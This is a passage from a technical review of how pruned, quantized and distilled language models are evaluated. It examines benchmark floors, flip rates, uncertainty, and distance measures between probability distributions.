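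The pruned models' average scores range from 1.8 points below to 1.4 points above those of the competitors trained on 250 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning individual weights keeps an advantage, while training from scratch can match or beat structured pruning. The averages only partly support this, because FLAP, a structured method, has the largest lead and SparseGPT with the 2:4 pattern is behind. FLAP's lead comes mainly from an 8.7-point difference on BoolQ, and its average lead on the other seven tasks is 0.3 points.

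Unstructured Wanda has the best average, 68.1, compared with 67.2 for training from scratch. Xu and colleagues also give an estimated error for each benchmark, which is missing from the method papers' tables. They calculate it as √(acc(1 − acc)/N), where acc is the accuracy as a fraction and N is the number of questions, and print every difference smaller than this error in grey.

| Benchmark | Wanda's lead over scratch | Published error | Grey |
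|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | +3.0 | 1.3 | no |
| ARC-Challenge | +3.1 | 1.4 | no |
| ARC-Easy | +0.3 | 1.0 | yes |
| HellaSwag | +1.0 | 0.4 | no |
| PIQA | +0.2 | 1.0 | yes |
| SciQ | +0.7 | 0.8 | yes |
| BoolQ | −0.4 | 0.8 | yes |
| OpenBookQA | −0.8 | 2.2 | yes |

Five of the eight differences are printed in grey, and WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge account for most of the lead. The grey printing is a helpful but lenient warning, because it is based on comparing the difference between two scores with the error of a single score. The averages have no error estimate.

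The published errors also cover only the choice of questions. A second training run with the data in another order would give a somewhat different model. Xu and colleagues state that they did not measure this effect, but their table gives a rough idea of its size. The two scratch models for unstructured Wanda and SparseGPT have the same architecture, share of zeros and training data, and differ in which weights are zero. Their WikiText-2 perplexities are almost the same, at 8.57 and 8.59, but their average accuracies are 67.2 and 66.3. The two scratch models with the 2:4 pattern are also 0.9 points apart. A difference as large as Wanda's 0.9-point lead over training from scratch can therefore appear between nearly equivalent models. If SparseGPT's 2:4 model had been compared with Wanda's scratch model, it would have been 0.5 points ahead instead of 0.4 behind.

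The detailed results also seem to mix two metrics. Among the models trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens, six of the variants score between 33.8% and 38.2% on OpenBookQA, but FLAP's scores 25.4% and Sheared LLaMA's 23.8%. One of the Minitron-width models has a score of 33.8% in one table and 24.2% in another. FLAP's score on this benchmark falls from 31.2% to 27.6% during further training, while its HellaSwag score rises from 38.1% to 72.8%. Some entries are probably acc and others acc_norm. This matters for ranking the methods, because if FLAP's OpenBookQA score were 38%, like Minitron-depth's, its average would be 67.8, close to unstructured Wanda's 68.1.

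A paper that introduced Wanda in the usual way would compare the pruned model only with its parent, which averaged 68.6%. It could then report that the pruned model keeps 99% of the parent's accuracy with half the parameters. But the model trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens reaches 98% of the parent's accuracy without inheriting anything from it. Most of the 99% therefore doesn't depend on whether pruning preserved the parent's abilities.

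Pruned weights can also hold something useful that benchmark scores don't show. Directly after pruning, before any further training, the Minitron-width model averaged 33.5% on the eight benchmarks, about what guessing would give. After training on 50 billion tokens, it reached 66.3%, while the model that started from random weights reached 59.9% on the same data.

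## Independent comparisons of many compression methods

In an independent comparison, a group with no method of its own to promote compares many compression methods on the same models and tests. Such studies also cover more kinds of tests, so they can show which abilities compression damages most. Their conclusions depend heavily on how they express a drop in score.

### Two early comparisons

*Compressing LLMs* (2023), published at ICLR 2024, introduced LLM-KICK, a collection of existing tests that compression researchers had not used. The tests cover facts learned in training, tasks where the prompt supplies the facts, and instruction following. Pruned models began to fail on knowledge tests at 25–30% sparsity, where perplexity had barely changed. The drop in accuracy also looked smaller on MMLU than on open factual questions, where guessing rarely produces a correct answer.

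Yang, He and colleagues (2024) compared seven pruning and quantization methods in *LLMCBench*. On LLaMA3-8B, the 8-bit models stayed within about 3 points of the dense model's MMLU score, while Wanda at 50% sparsity lost 21 points. This comparison favors quantization because 8-bit quantization is very mild. At 4 bits they measured only perplexity, but quantization again did better than pruning. Perplexity rose from 5.54 to 5.75 with GPTQ and 6.14 with AWQ, compared with 7.55 for SparseGPT and 8.61 for Wanda.

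Yang and colleagues also recommend pruning for people who care mainly about "inference ability", a group of tests that includes HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. Their own results contradict this advice, since quantized models scored 97 to 100 on that group and pruned models 76 to 91, on a scale where the dense models score 100. The pruned models did lose less on that group than on MMLU and ARC.

One test in the group, QNLI, could not have shown any loss because it has two possible answers and the dense models scored 50.5% and 50.9%, about what guessing would give. LLM-Pruner reduced LLaMA3-8B's MMLU score from 61.4% to 29.9%, but the pruned model scored 50.6% on QNLI, which counts as 99% retention.

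### Raw retention and the guessing floor

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared pruning, quantization and distillation on more than 40 datasets. Besides the usual multiple-choice tests, they used GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics), where the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. They summarise each ability by its retention, which is the compressed model's score divided by the dense model's.

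As with Compresso's MMLU scores, this ratio overstates how much ability the model keeps on multiple-choice tests, because guessing alone earns points. The table therefore gives both the retention and the share of the lead over guessing that LLaMA-3.1-8B kept after Wanda removed half its weights. Brackets show the 95% intervals that von Rad and colleagues report for some tests. The score expected from guessing is 50% for PIQA and WinoGrande, 0% for GSM8K and MATH-500, and 25% for the rest.

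| Test | Dense | Wanda, 50% | Share of score kept | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.4 (60.6–62.2) | 40.6 (39.8–41.4) | 66% | 43% |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.5 (50.6–56.3) | 45.0 (42.1–47.8) | 84% | 70% |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 (78.3–79.9) | 68.2 (67.3–69.1) | 86% | 80% |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 68.2 | 88% | 82% |
| PIQA | 80.7 | 76.0 | 94% | 85% |
| WinoGrande | 73.2 | 70.2 | 96% | 87% |
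| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3 (27.1–40.2) | 23.3 (18.0–29.7) | 70% | none |
| GSM8K | 76.8 (74.4–79.0) | 19.5 (17.4–21.7) | 25% | 25% |
| MATH-500 | 30.2 (26.3–34.4) | 7.6 (5.6–10.3) | 25% | 25% |

*UNICOMP*'s main claim is that compression has a "knowledge bias", meaning that it spares knowledge and damages reasoning. This pruned model scores 84 on knowledge and 40 on reasoning, but a model that guessed every answer would score 43 on knowledge. The knowledge score averages several tests, including HellaSwag and PIQA, and the most knowledge-heavy of them, MMLU, lost the most. The pruned model kept 66% of its raw MMLU score and 25% of its raw GSM8K score, but only 43% of its MMLU lead over guessing.

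The floor inflates the reasoning score too. With Wanda's 2:4 pattern, the same model has a reasoning score of 30.7. GPQA-Diamond contributes 24.6 of those points, even though the model's 24.6% on that test is no better than guessing. The dense model's lead on the test is so uncertain, from 2 to 15 points, that dividing by it makes little sense.

The LLaMA rows have a further problem. For the dense model and six compressed copies, all the scores on MMLU, ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande match, to two decimals, those that Yang and colleagues published for the older LLaMA3-8B. Two different models would not agree on 42 scores by chance. *UNICOMP* doesn't mention reusing scores, but most likely these come from Llama 3 and the mathematics scores come from Llama 3.1. The GPTQ and AWQ rows are also labeled "4-bit" in *UNICOMP* but "8-bit" in *LLMCBench*, so they are poor evidence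 that 4-bit quantization leaves knowledge intact.

Floors can also reverse a conclusion. The test Global-MMLU-Lite puts MMLU questions in many languages. From its results, von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression does no consistent extra harm to languages with little training text, such as Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. For the pruned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, their averages give:

| Pruning | Score kept, high-resource languages | Score kept, low-resource | Lead kept, high-resource | Lead kept, low-resource |
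|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 75% | 67% | 57% | 30% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 54% | 59% | 21% | 14% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 83% | 79% | 71% | 55% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 64% | 64% | 38% | 25% |

The low-resource languages lost a larger share of their lead over guessing in all four cases, though the raw ratios show no clear pattern. The dense LLaMA scores only 47% in these languages, so guessing makes up more than half of that score and hides much of the damage in the raw ratios. All four pruned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B also lost a larger share of their lead in the low-resource languages. By contrast, LLaMA quantized with GPTQ or AWQ kept slightly more of its lead in the low-resource languages than in the others.

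### Quantization and distillation

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs or internal values of the original. The students in *UNICOMP* inherit their weights from the original through pruning, so they are also compressed models. *UNICOMP*'s results for two 3-billion-parameter models allow a cleaner comparison than the LLaMA-3.1-8B rows. The table shows the share of the original's lead over guessing that each compressed model kept. AWQ used 4 bits, Wanda removed half the weights, and the students have about half the parameters. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

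| Test | LLaMA-3.2-3B: AWQ | Wanda | Distilled | Qwen-2.5-3B: AWQ | Wanda | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 96% | 68% | 65% | 96% | 75% | 74% |
| ARC-Challenge | 99% | 59% | 95% | 105% | 73% | 84% |
| HellaSwag | 98% | 77% | 72% | 97% | 78% | 71% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 38% | 46% | 97% | 64% | 46% |
| MATH-500 | 91% | 28% | 24% | 71% | 31% | 9% |
| IFBench | 99% | 79% | 60% | 99% | 79% | 41% |

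AWQ did best on every test. It also shrinks LLaMA-3.1-8B from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes at 4 bits, while the copy pruned with Wanda still takes up 15.0 because ordinary storage keeps the zeros. The one large loss from 4-bit quantization is on MATH-500, where AWQ lowered Qwen-2.5-3B from 67.4% to 47.8%. GPTQ lowered it only to 60.8%, so the bit width alone doesn't explain the loss. A plausible reason, which von Rad and colleagues suggest but don't test, is that small rounding errors add up over a long chain of reasoning.

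The distilled models are the clearest example of how a good MMLU score can mislead. NVIDIA's two Minitron models are distilled versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, one with fewer layers and one with narrower layers. The shallow model scored higher than the narrow one on MMLU (60.9% against 58.0%) but much lower on GSM8K (30.0% against 51.6%). Both differences are well outside the published intervals, so anyone choosing between the two by MMLU would pick the one that is far worse at mathematics. *UNICOMP* also estimates that making such models takes 120 to 140 hours on about 256 processors, while GPTQ and AWQ took less than 20 minutes.

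Many recent models are trained to reason at length before answering. GSM8K scores for two families of these, with pruning again at 50% and quantization at 4 bits, were:

| Model | Dense | Wanda | SparseGPT | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.0 | 12.1 | 17.9 | 49.7 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.5 | 57.8 | 50.0 | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.0 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
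| Qwen3-14B | 89.3 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.7 | 72.6 | 0.8 | 65.0 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 71.0 | 46.0 | 49.1 | 67.0 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 93.0 | 85.9 | 88.4 | 92.5 | 92.3 |

Larger models tolerate compression better, apart from Qwen3-32B, whose scores probably reflect a fault in the test. The dense 32B model scores below the 4B one, and the copy pruned with SparseGPT scores 0.8% even though its perplexity, 7.9, is better than the Wanda copy's 8.7. A model that still predicts text that well is unlikely to have lost all ability to do arithmetic. It more likely failed to finish its answers or put them in the expected format.

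A similar failure may explain an experiment that seems to strongly support the knowledge bias. When von Rad and colleagues pruned only one region of LLaMA-3.1-8B at a time, removing under 10% of all weights, knowledge scores stayed at 93 to 97 but reasoning scores fell to between 10 and 21, lower than the 40 left after removing 50% of weights throughout the model. A reasoning score of 10, averaged over the usual three tests, also means that the model got at most about 10% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, so it must have failed to give a readable answer to most questions.

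*UNICOMP* also tests safety, fairness and privacy. Across 17 compressed models, retained performance had rank correlations of −0.04 with safety, 0.36 with fairness and 0.33 with privacy. Von Rad and colleagues rightly warn against inferring safety from accuracy. But with 17 models, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The automatic judge of jailbreak replies (answers to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) agreed with human labels in only 8 of 13 checked cases.

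### Broad and rare knowledge

In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 35 versions of six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared three kinds of 4-bit quantization to SparseGPT pruning at 50% sparsity, both unstructured and 2:4. Their knowledge tests were C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and RoleEval, which asks about particular people and characters in Chinese and English. They conclude that compression damages such rare, "long-tail" knowledge before broad knowledge.

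The raw ratios only partly support this. After unstructured pruning, Llama-3.1-8B kept 72% of its C-Eval score and 77% of its Chinese RoleEval score, which is the opposite of the claim. But both tests have four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%, and the dense model scores only 39% on the Chinese RoleEval questions. Most of that score could therefore come from guessing. Correcting for the 25% floor makes the pattern consistent. The next table shows the share of its lead over guessing that each model kept, along with results for GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, whose floor is zero.

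| Model, 50% unstructured | C-Eval | RoleEval, Chinese | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 59% | 93% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 38% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | 63% | 103% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-16B | 53% | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84% | 70% | 96% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78% | 65% | 95% | 93% |

All six models lost more on RoleEval than on C-Eval, but it is less clear whether rarity is the cause. RoleEval is also harder for every dense model, and the models may have learned its answers less well for reasons other than rarity. The RoleEval scores with no examples and with five are almost all identical, which suggests that the software never added the examples. This doesn't affect the comparison between dense and pruned models, but the two sets of scores don't independently confirm each other.

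The GSM8K column is more surprising. In all six models, school mathematics survived pruning better than exam knowledge did, which is the reverse of the knowledge bias in *UNICOMP*. C-Eval is in Chinese and Ning and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers, so the calibration text may have favoured mathematics written in English. The way they read the answers matters too. GSM8K has a strict score, which accepts only a number after a fixed marker, and a flexible score, which looks for a number anywhere. The table uses the flexible one. For Qwen2.5-7B the two give opposite results:

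| Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 33.5 | 76.0 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 16.9 | 72.3 |
| SparseGPT, 50% unstructured | 43.7 | 70.4 |

GPTQ halved the model's strict score in mathematics, while pruning raised it by 10 points. Both methods lowered the flexible score modestly. The largest change was in how often the model used the marker.

*ACE-Compression* found instruction following fairly robust to unstructured pruning. On the IFEval test, Llama-3.1-8B followed every instruction in 75% of prompts before pruning, 67% after unstructured pruning and 39% after 2:4 pruning. It followed 82%, 75% and 53% of individual instructions, respectively, so pruned models often follow most of a request but miss one part of it.

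### Accuracy and uncertainty

A compressed model might choose the right answer as often as before but with less certainty. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) tests this on 12 models with conformal prediction, a method that has a model return a set of possible answers instead of one. The test uses 2,000 questions from each of five datasets, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Every question has six lettered options, two of which are always "I don't know" and "None of the above". The simpler of its two versions works like this:

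1. On half of the questions, record the probability that the model gives to the correct letter.
2. Find the level that this probability reaches on 90% of those questions, say 0.12.
3. On the other half, keep every option with a probability of at least 0.12.

If the model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.25 and every other letter less than 0.12, the set is A and B. The procedure guarantees that sets contain the correct answer about 90% of the time, however bad the model is. A weaker model needs larger sets to reach that rate, so the average set size measures uncertainty.

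Quantizing weights to 4 bits while keeping activations at 16 bits usually left accuracy and average set size close to the original model's. Llama-3.1-8B went from 66.3% accuracy and an average set size of 2.45 to 67.6% and 2.53 with AWQ, and to 66.4% and 2.35 with GPTQ. Across the nine models in the main results, this kind of quantization increased set size by at most 0.24. Pruning Llama-3.1-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda lowered its accuracy to 43.7% and raised its set size to 2.94.

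The paper concludes that accuracy and uncertainty often do not change together, but the evidence is limited for models that lose little accuracy when compressed. Llama-2-13B lost 1.0 point of accuracy with AWQ while its average prediction set grew from 2.60 to 2.80 options, which fits the claim, but the paper gives no error estimates for set size. The share of sets that contain the correct answer also varies around 90% by chance, and sets are smaller when that share is lower. The sweep below shows the size of this effect, with accuracy and set size for Llama-3.1-8B as Wanda removes more weights. CosmosQA is a reading test.

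| Weights removed | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.4 / 2.54 | 87.0 / 1.13 | 56.9 / 2.70 |
| 10% | 63.4 / 2.53 | 86.7 / 1.16 | 56.3 / 2.62 |
| 20% | 63.2 / 2.56 | 86.1 / 1.16 | 58.0 / 2.63 |
| 30% | 62.0 / 2.37 | 83.9 / 1.19 | 59.1 / 2.47 |
| 40% | 56.9 / 2.69 | 81.1 / 1.41 | 48.4 / 3.00 |
| 50% | 48.7 / 2.89 | 61.8 / 2.24 | 28.0 / 3.38 |

At 30%, the HellaSwag sets were smaller than the dense model's (2.47 compared with 2.70), but they also contained the correct answer less often (89.4% of the time compared with 92.5%). The lower coverage probably accounts for at least part of the drop in size, so a change of 0.2 on one dataset is not reliable evidence that the model is more certain.

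The sweep shows that damage can increase suddenly. CosmosQA sets grew by 0.28 options up to 40% sparsity, then by another 0.83 in the next step. Accuracy also dropped sharply in that step, so in this case a researcher tracking only accuracy would have noticed the damage.

Models with similar accuracy differ most in set size when they barely work. LLM-Pruner and SliceGPT, another structured method, reduced Llama-2-7B to almost the same accuracy, 25.2% and 26.4%, but their set sizes were 5.74 and 3.74. The two extra options, "I don't know" and "None of the above", may explain most of this difference. A model that guesses among the other four options needs 3.6 options to include the correct answer 90% of the time, while one that guesses among all six needs 5.4.

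### Which losses come first

In all the studies, 4-bit weight-only quantization usually lowered scores less than removing half the weights. For each of the six models in *ACE-Compression*, for example, every 4-bit copy scored above both pruned copies on C-Eval. There are exceptions, such as the pruned Qwen2.5-14B, which scored slightly higher on GSM8K than the model's 4-bit copies. The pattern also does not extend to quantizing activations. In *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?*, quantizing both weights and activations to 4 bits with QuaRot lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 70.4% to 18.3%, while pruning with Wanda left it at 63.4%.

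They also agree that the 2:4 pattern does more harm than unstructured pruning, and that PIQA and WinoGrande are among the last tests on which scores drop. On LLaMA2-7B, Wanda at 50% sparsity kept 99% of the unpruned model's margin over random guessing on WinoGrande and 92% on PIQA, but 83% on ARC-Challenge and 30% on MMLU. An average that includes WinoGrande and PIQA but leaves out MMLU will therefore make pruning look less harmful.

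The rest of the order varies by model. Wanda lowered the LLaMA 8B model's performance more on MMLU than on ARC-Challenge. Qwen-2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, keeping 90% of its MMLU lead but 67% of its ARC-Challenge lead after pruning. It also kept 87% of its GSM8K score, almost the same as on MMLU. Its reasoning clearly suffered more only on the harder MATH-500, where it kept 56%. The claim that multi-step tasks degrade first therefore fits hard mathematics, but not every task with several steps.

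The order also depends on the prompt format. HellaSwag looks robust when the harness scores the full text of each ending, with 80% of the lead intact in the LLaMA 8B results. With six lettered options, Wanda reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score from 56.9% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four real endings. HellaSwag fell much further than MMLU in this format. The pruned model probably still recognised a natural continuation but struggled to match it to a letter, which some models cannot do even before compression.

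This format also adds to the floor problem. The dense Falcon-7B scored 24.4% on average and its Wanda-pruned copy scored 24.6%, which counts as 100% retention even though the dense model did no better than chance.

### What a shared protocol leaves open

Methods run with the same software can still be unequally tuned. *UNICOMP* uses default settings throughout, which favors methods whose defaults suit the newer models. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning and colleagues made the pruned models themselves but used GPTQ and AWQ models that others had published. The studies also don't define equal compression. They compare 50% sparsity with 8-bit quantization in one case and 4-bit in another, and also with 20% structured pruning. A fairer comparison would fix the memory or running time and use each method's best settings within that limit.

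Calibration data may matter as much as the choice of method. When von Rad and colleagues replaced SparseGPT's usual web text with training questions from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, the pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 36.9% to 55.0% on GSM8K. This 18-point gain is slightly larger than SparseGPT's 17-point lead over Wanda with the default data. The new calibration text came from the same sources as the tests, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning. The change also lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's HellaSwag score, from 75.4% to 71.1% with SparseGPT and from 79.6% to 54.7% with AWQ.

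The two 2026 studies of mathematics report different results for the same model and method. SparseGPT at 50% sparsity kept 48% of Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score in *UNICOMP* and 64% in *ACE-Compression*. The obvious difference is the calibration data, which was web text in one study and Alpaca instructions in the other, but the prompts and the rules for extracting answers may also differ. Neither study repeated its pruning with several calibration samples, so part of the gap could be due to chance. The intervals in *UNICOMP* and the error estimates published by Xu and colleagues reflect only the choice of test questions.

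## Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

An accuracy score is a total, and two models can reach the same total by getting different questions right. To see whether this has happened, a researcher compares the dense and compressed models' answers one question at a time. Each question falls into one of four groups: both models are right, both are wrong, only the dense model is right (a loss), or only the compressed model is right (a gain). Gains and losses together are flips. As shares of all questions,

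change in accuracy = gains − losses

flip rate = gains + losses

When two models have equal accuracy, one gets right as many of the other's wrong answers as it gets wrong of the other's right answers, but both numbers can be large. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calculates the limits of correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models get right. If both models score 60%, their agreement can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. At 60% agreement there are no flips, and at 20% the flip rate is 80%. Two unrelated models that each score 60% would have a flip rate of about 48%.

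Subtracting the agreement from 100% overstates the flip rate, because it also counts the questions both models get wrong. Rababah and colleagues make this mistake when they read an agreement of 68.2% as a flip rate of 31.8%. Their accuracies for the same model imply a flip rate of about 15%.

### Six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed how common flips are in compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They used the harness to test five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families under six quantization schemes. These were bitsandbytes and GPTQ, each at 8 and 4 bits, 4-bit AWQ, and SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. The table gives their MMLU results with five solved examples in the prompt. Each cell shows the change in accuracy in points, then the flip rate in percent.

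| Model | Dense accuracy | GPTQ, 8-bit | bitsandbytes, 8-bit | SmoothQuant, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | bitsandbytes, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.21 | +0.08 / 0.60 | −0.30 / 4.15 | −2.36 / 13.62 | −0.62 / 7.50 | −0.58 / 8.26 | −1.51 / 10.65 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.54 | +0.07 / 0.43 | −0.10 / 3.35 | −1.34 / 8.65 | −0.15 / 6.36 | −0.14 / 6.49 | −1.31 / 8.09 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.17 | −0.01 / 0.26 | −0.55 / 3.32 | −0.24 / 3.73 | −0.76 / 4.05 | −0.45 / 4.26 | −0.78 / 5.65 |
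| Yi 6B | 62.95 | +0.15 / 1.40 | 0.00 / 3.62 | not given | −1.00 / 7.66 | −1.53 / 9.36 | −2.07 / 10.90 |
| Yi 34B | 74.89 | +0.03 / 1.05 | +0.05 / 2.51 | not given | −0.68 / 4.47 | −1.71 / 7.05 | −1.57 / 7.44 |

Only 8-bit GPTQ, which does not quantize the activations, reproduced nearly all the original answers. The 8-bit bitsandbytes version of Yi 6B was exactly as accurate as the original, but 3.6% of its answers had flipped. With AWQ, Llama 2 13B lost 0.15 points of accuracy, and its answers flipped on 6.4% of the questions, or about 900 of MMLU's 14,042.

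Dutta and colleagues describe the accuracy changes as negligible, between 0 and 2 points. Most are that small, but the model with the highest flip rate, 13.6%, lost 2.4 points, and some losses on LAMBADA are nearly 3 points. The SmoothQuant results for the Yi models are also missing, and a separate table shows that SmoothQuant changed 36% of the answers Yi 34B had got right on MMLU, so that model's accuracy probably dropped a great deal.

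Harder benchmarks generally had more flips. These are averages over the five models with 4-bit bitsandbytes quantization:

| Benchmark | Dense accuracy | Change in accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.8% | −1.0 | 4.0% |
| PIQA | 78.7% | −0.5 | 5.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 72.3% | −0.7 | 5.8% |
| WinoGrande | 72.0% | −0.4 | 8.5% |
| LAMBADA | 68.5% | −1.4 | 8.0% |
| MMLU | 60.4% | −1.4 | 8.5% |
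| ARC-Challenge | 50.1% | −0.5 | 7.7% |

WinoGrande doesn't fit the pattern well. The dense models scored about the same on it as on ARC-Easy, but it had many more flips. One reason is that it has only two options, so every changed answer is a flip. On a four-option test, a model can also move from one wrong answer to another, which Dutta and colleagues leave out of the flip rate. Including these changes would raise the MMLU flip rates by about 43%. WinoGrande's reliance on a single late word may also contribute.

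Pruning gave similar results. When Dutta and colleagues removed the last layers of Llama 2 13B one at a time, its MMLU accuracy changed little at first, while the flip rate rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed. With Wanda, flips also rose steadily at sparsities where accuracy had barely changed. SliceGPT, which deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices, produced many flips even when it removed very little.

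An 8-bit copy of Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, the same as the original, but had a flip rate of 12.4%. On TriviaQA, a much easier test of general knowledge, the 8-bit and 4-bit copies flipped on only 2% to 5% of the questions.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

One would expect compression to produce far more losses than gains, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a wrong answer can change and still be wrong. The dense models also answered more than half the questions correctly on most benchmarks, so they had more right answers to lose.

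Dutta and colleagues explain the near-balance with the top margin, which is the difference between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely options. If a model gives option A a probability of 0.45 and option B 0.40, its top margin is 0.05, and a small disturbance can make B the answer. The same disturbance would not change the answer if A had 0.90 and B had 0.05, a margin of 0.85. On MMLU, the average top margin of Llama 2 70B was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. The other four models also had larger average margins when they were right.

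Wrong answers are therefore more likely to change. 4-bit bitsandbytes quantization changed 5.0% of Llama 2 70B's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Across all models and schemes in the same table, wrong answers changed about 1.5 to 5 times as often as right ones.

Here is what those rates mean for 1,000 typical MMLU questions, rounded to whole questions:

| | Questions | Same answer | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
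|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model right | 632 | 600 | – | 32 |
| Dense model wrong | 368 | 319 | 24 | 25 |

The compressed model gets 600 + 24 = 624 questions right, so its accuracy falls from 63.2% to 62.4%. The net loss is 8 questions, but 81 answers changed, 56 of them flips. If the wrong answers had changed as rarely as the right ones, only about 18 of them would have changed and perhaps 9 would have become right, so accuracy would have fallen by 2.3 points.

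About half of the wrong answers that changed became right, although switching at random to one of the other three options would be right only a third of the time. This is probably because a model that narrowly misses the right answer often ranks it second.

Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right do not cancel exactly. In the MMLU table, all five models lost accuracy with 4-bit quantization, whether by bitsandbytes, AWQ or GPTQ. A model can have a small real loss in accuracy along with a much larger number of flips that nearly cancel.

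Top margins also suggest that flips are less serious than the "severe divergence" Dutta and colleagues see in them. If the dense model gave the right option a probability of 0.41 and a wrong one 0.40, its correct answer was partly luck. A flip on such a question, in either direction, reflects little change in knowledge.

Experiments by Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, support this reading. They rounded the weights of two small Qwen3 models and asked 8,398 questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag in the lettered format. They counted every changed letter, including changes from one wrong answer to another:

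| Model | Copies compared | Accuracy | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16-bit and 8-bit | 49.6% and 49.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8-bit and 6-bit | 49.5% and 49.8% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8-bit and 6-bit | 67.5% and 67.6% | 9.8% |

The changes were mostly in answers where the model's uncertainty was already high. Khan and T scored each of the 8-bit model's answers by how little probability the 6-bit copy gave it. For Qwen3-0.6B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the 8-bit model's uncertainty, and it was no better than that uncertainty at predicting which answers were wrong.

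Rounding also changed about as many answers as random noise did. Rounding Qwen3-0.6B to 4 bits changed 51% of its answers. Khan and T then made five copies of the original model and added random noise to their weights, with the same average size as the rounding errors. Between 45% and 68% of the answers changed in each copy.

A flip rate, like an accuracy, therefore needs a floor for comparison. Abbas and colleagues found that the make-up of batches alone can change answers, so running the dense model twice with different batches would show how many answers change without compression.

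### The stability metric

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) noticed the same problem independently while pruning layers. In *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, they removed a run of consecutive layers from Llama 2 7B and found that its accuracy on some tests went up. On the 3,498 questions in the high-school part of the reading test RACE, the pruned model got 305 wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 353 right that the original had missed. Accuracy rose from 35.5% to 36.9%, while 18.8% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

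Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overstate how well a pruned model works, because some of the gains are probably lucky guesses. They propose a metric called stability instead. For each question, they calculate the dense model's perplexity on every option and take the standard deviation of these values, std. A large spread means that the model clearly preferred some options to others. Stability is then

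stability = Σ exp(stdᵢ) over questions without a flip / Σ exp(stdᵢ) over all questions

The spread was larger on questions whose result stayed the same than on those that flipped, which agrees with the top-margin explanation. The stability formula is meant to penalise a flip more when the dense model was confident, but it barely does so at the values in the paper. The average spread on RACE was about 0.001, so exp(std) is about 1.001 for a typical question and all questions count almost equally. Stability is therefore about 81%, which is just 100% minus the flip rate.

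### Two distances between probability distributions

A flip registers only when an answer crosses the line between right and wrong. Two other measures use the probabilities themselves and also react to smaller shifts. Let p(v) be the probability that the dense model gives to token v at some position, and q(v) the compressed model's probability for the same token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

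KL = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

and the total variation is

TV = ½ · Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary, and both measures are zero if the two distributions are identical. Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it can't exceed 1. KL divergence has no upper limit and becomes very large when the compressed model assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely under the dense model. Researchers average either measure over many positions.

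Suppose that only three tokens are possible and the dense model gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10.

| Compressed model | Total variation | KL divergence | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46, 0.43, 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.0032 | unchanged |
| 0.42, 0.46, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.0130 | changed |

The shift in the lower row is twice as large. It doubles the total variation but quadruples the KL divergence.

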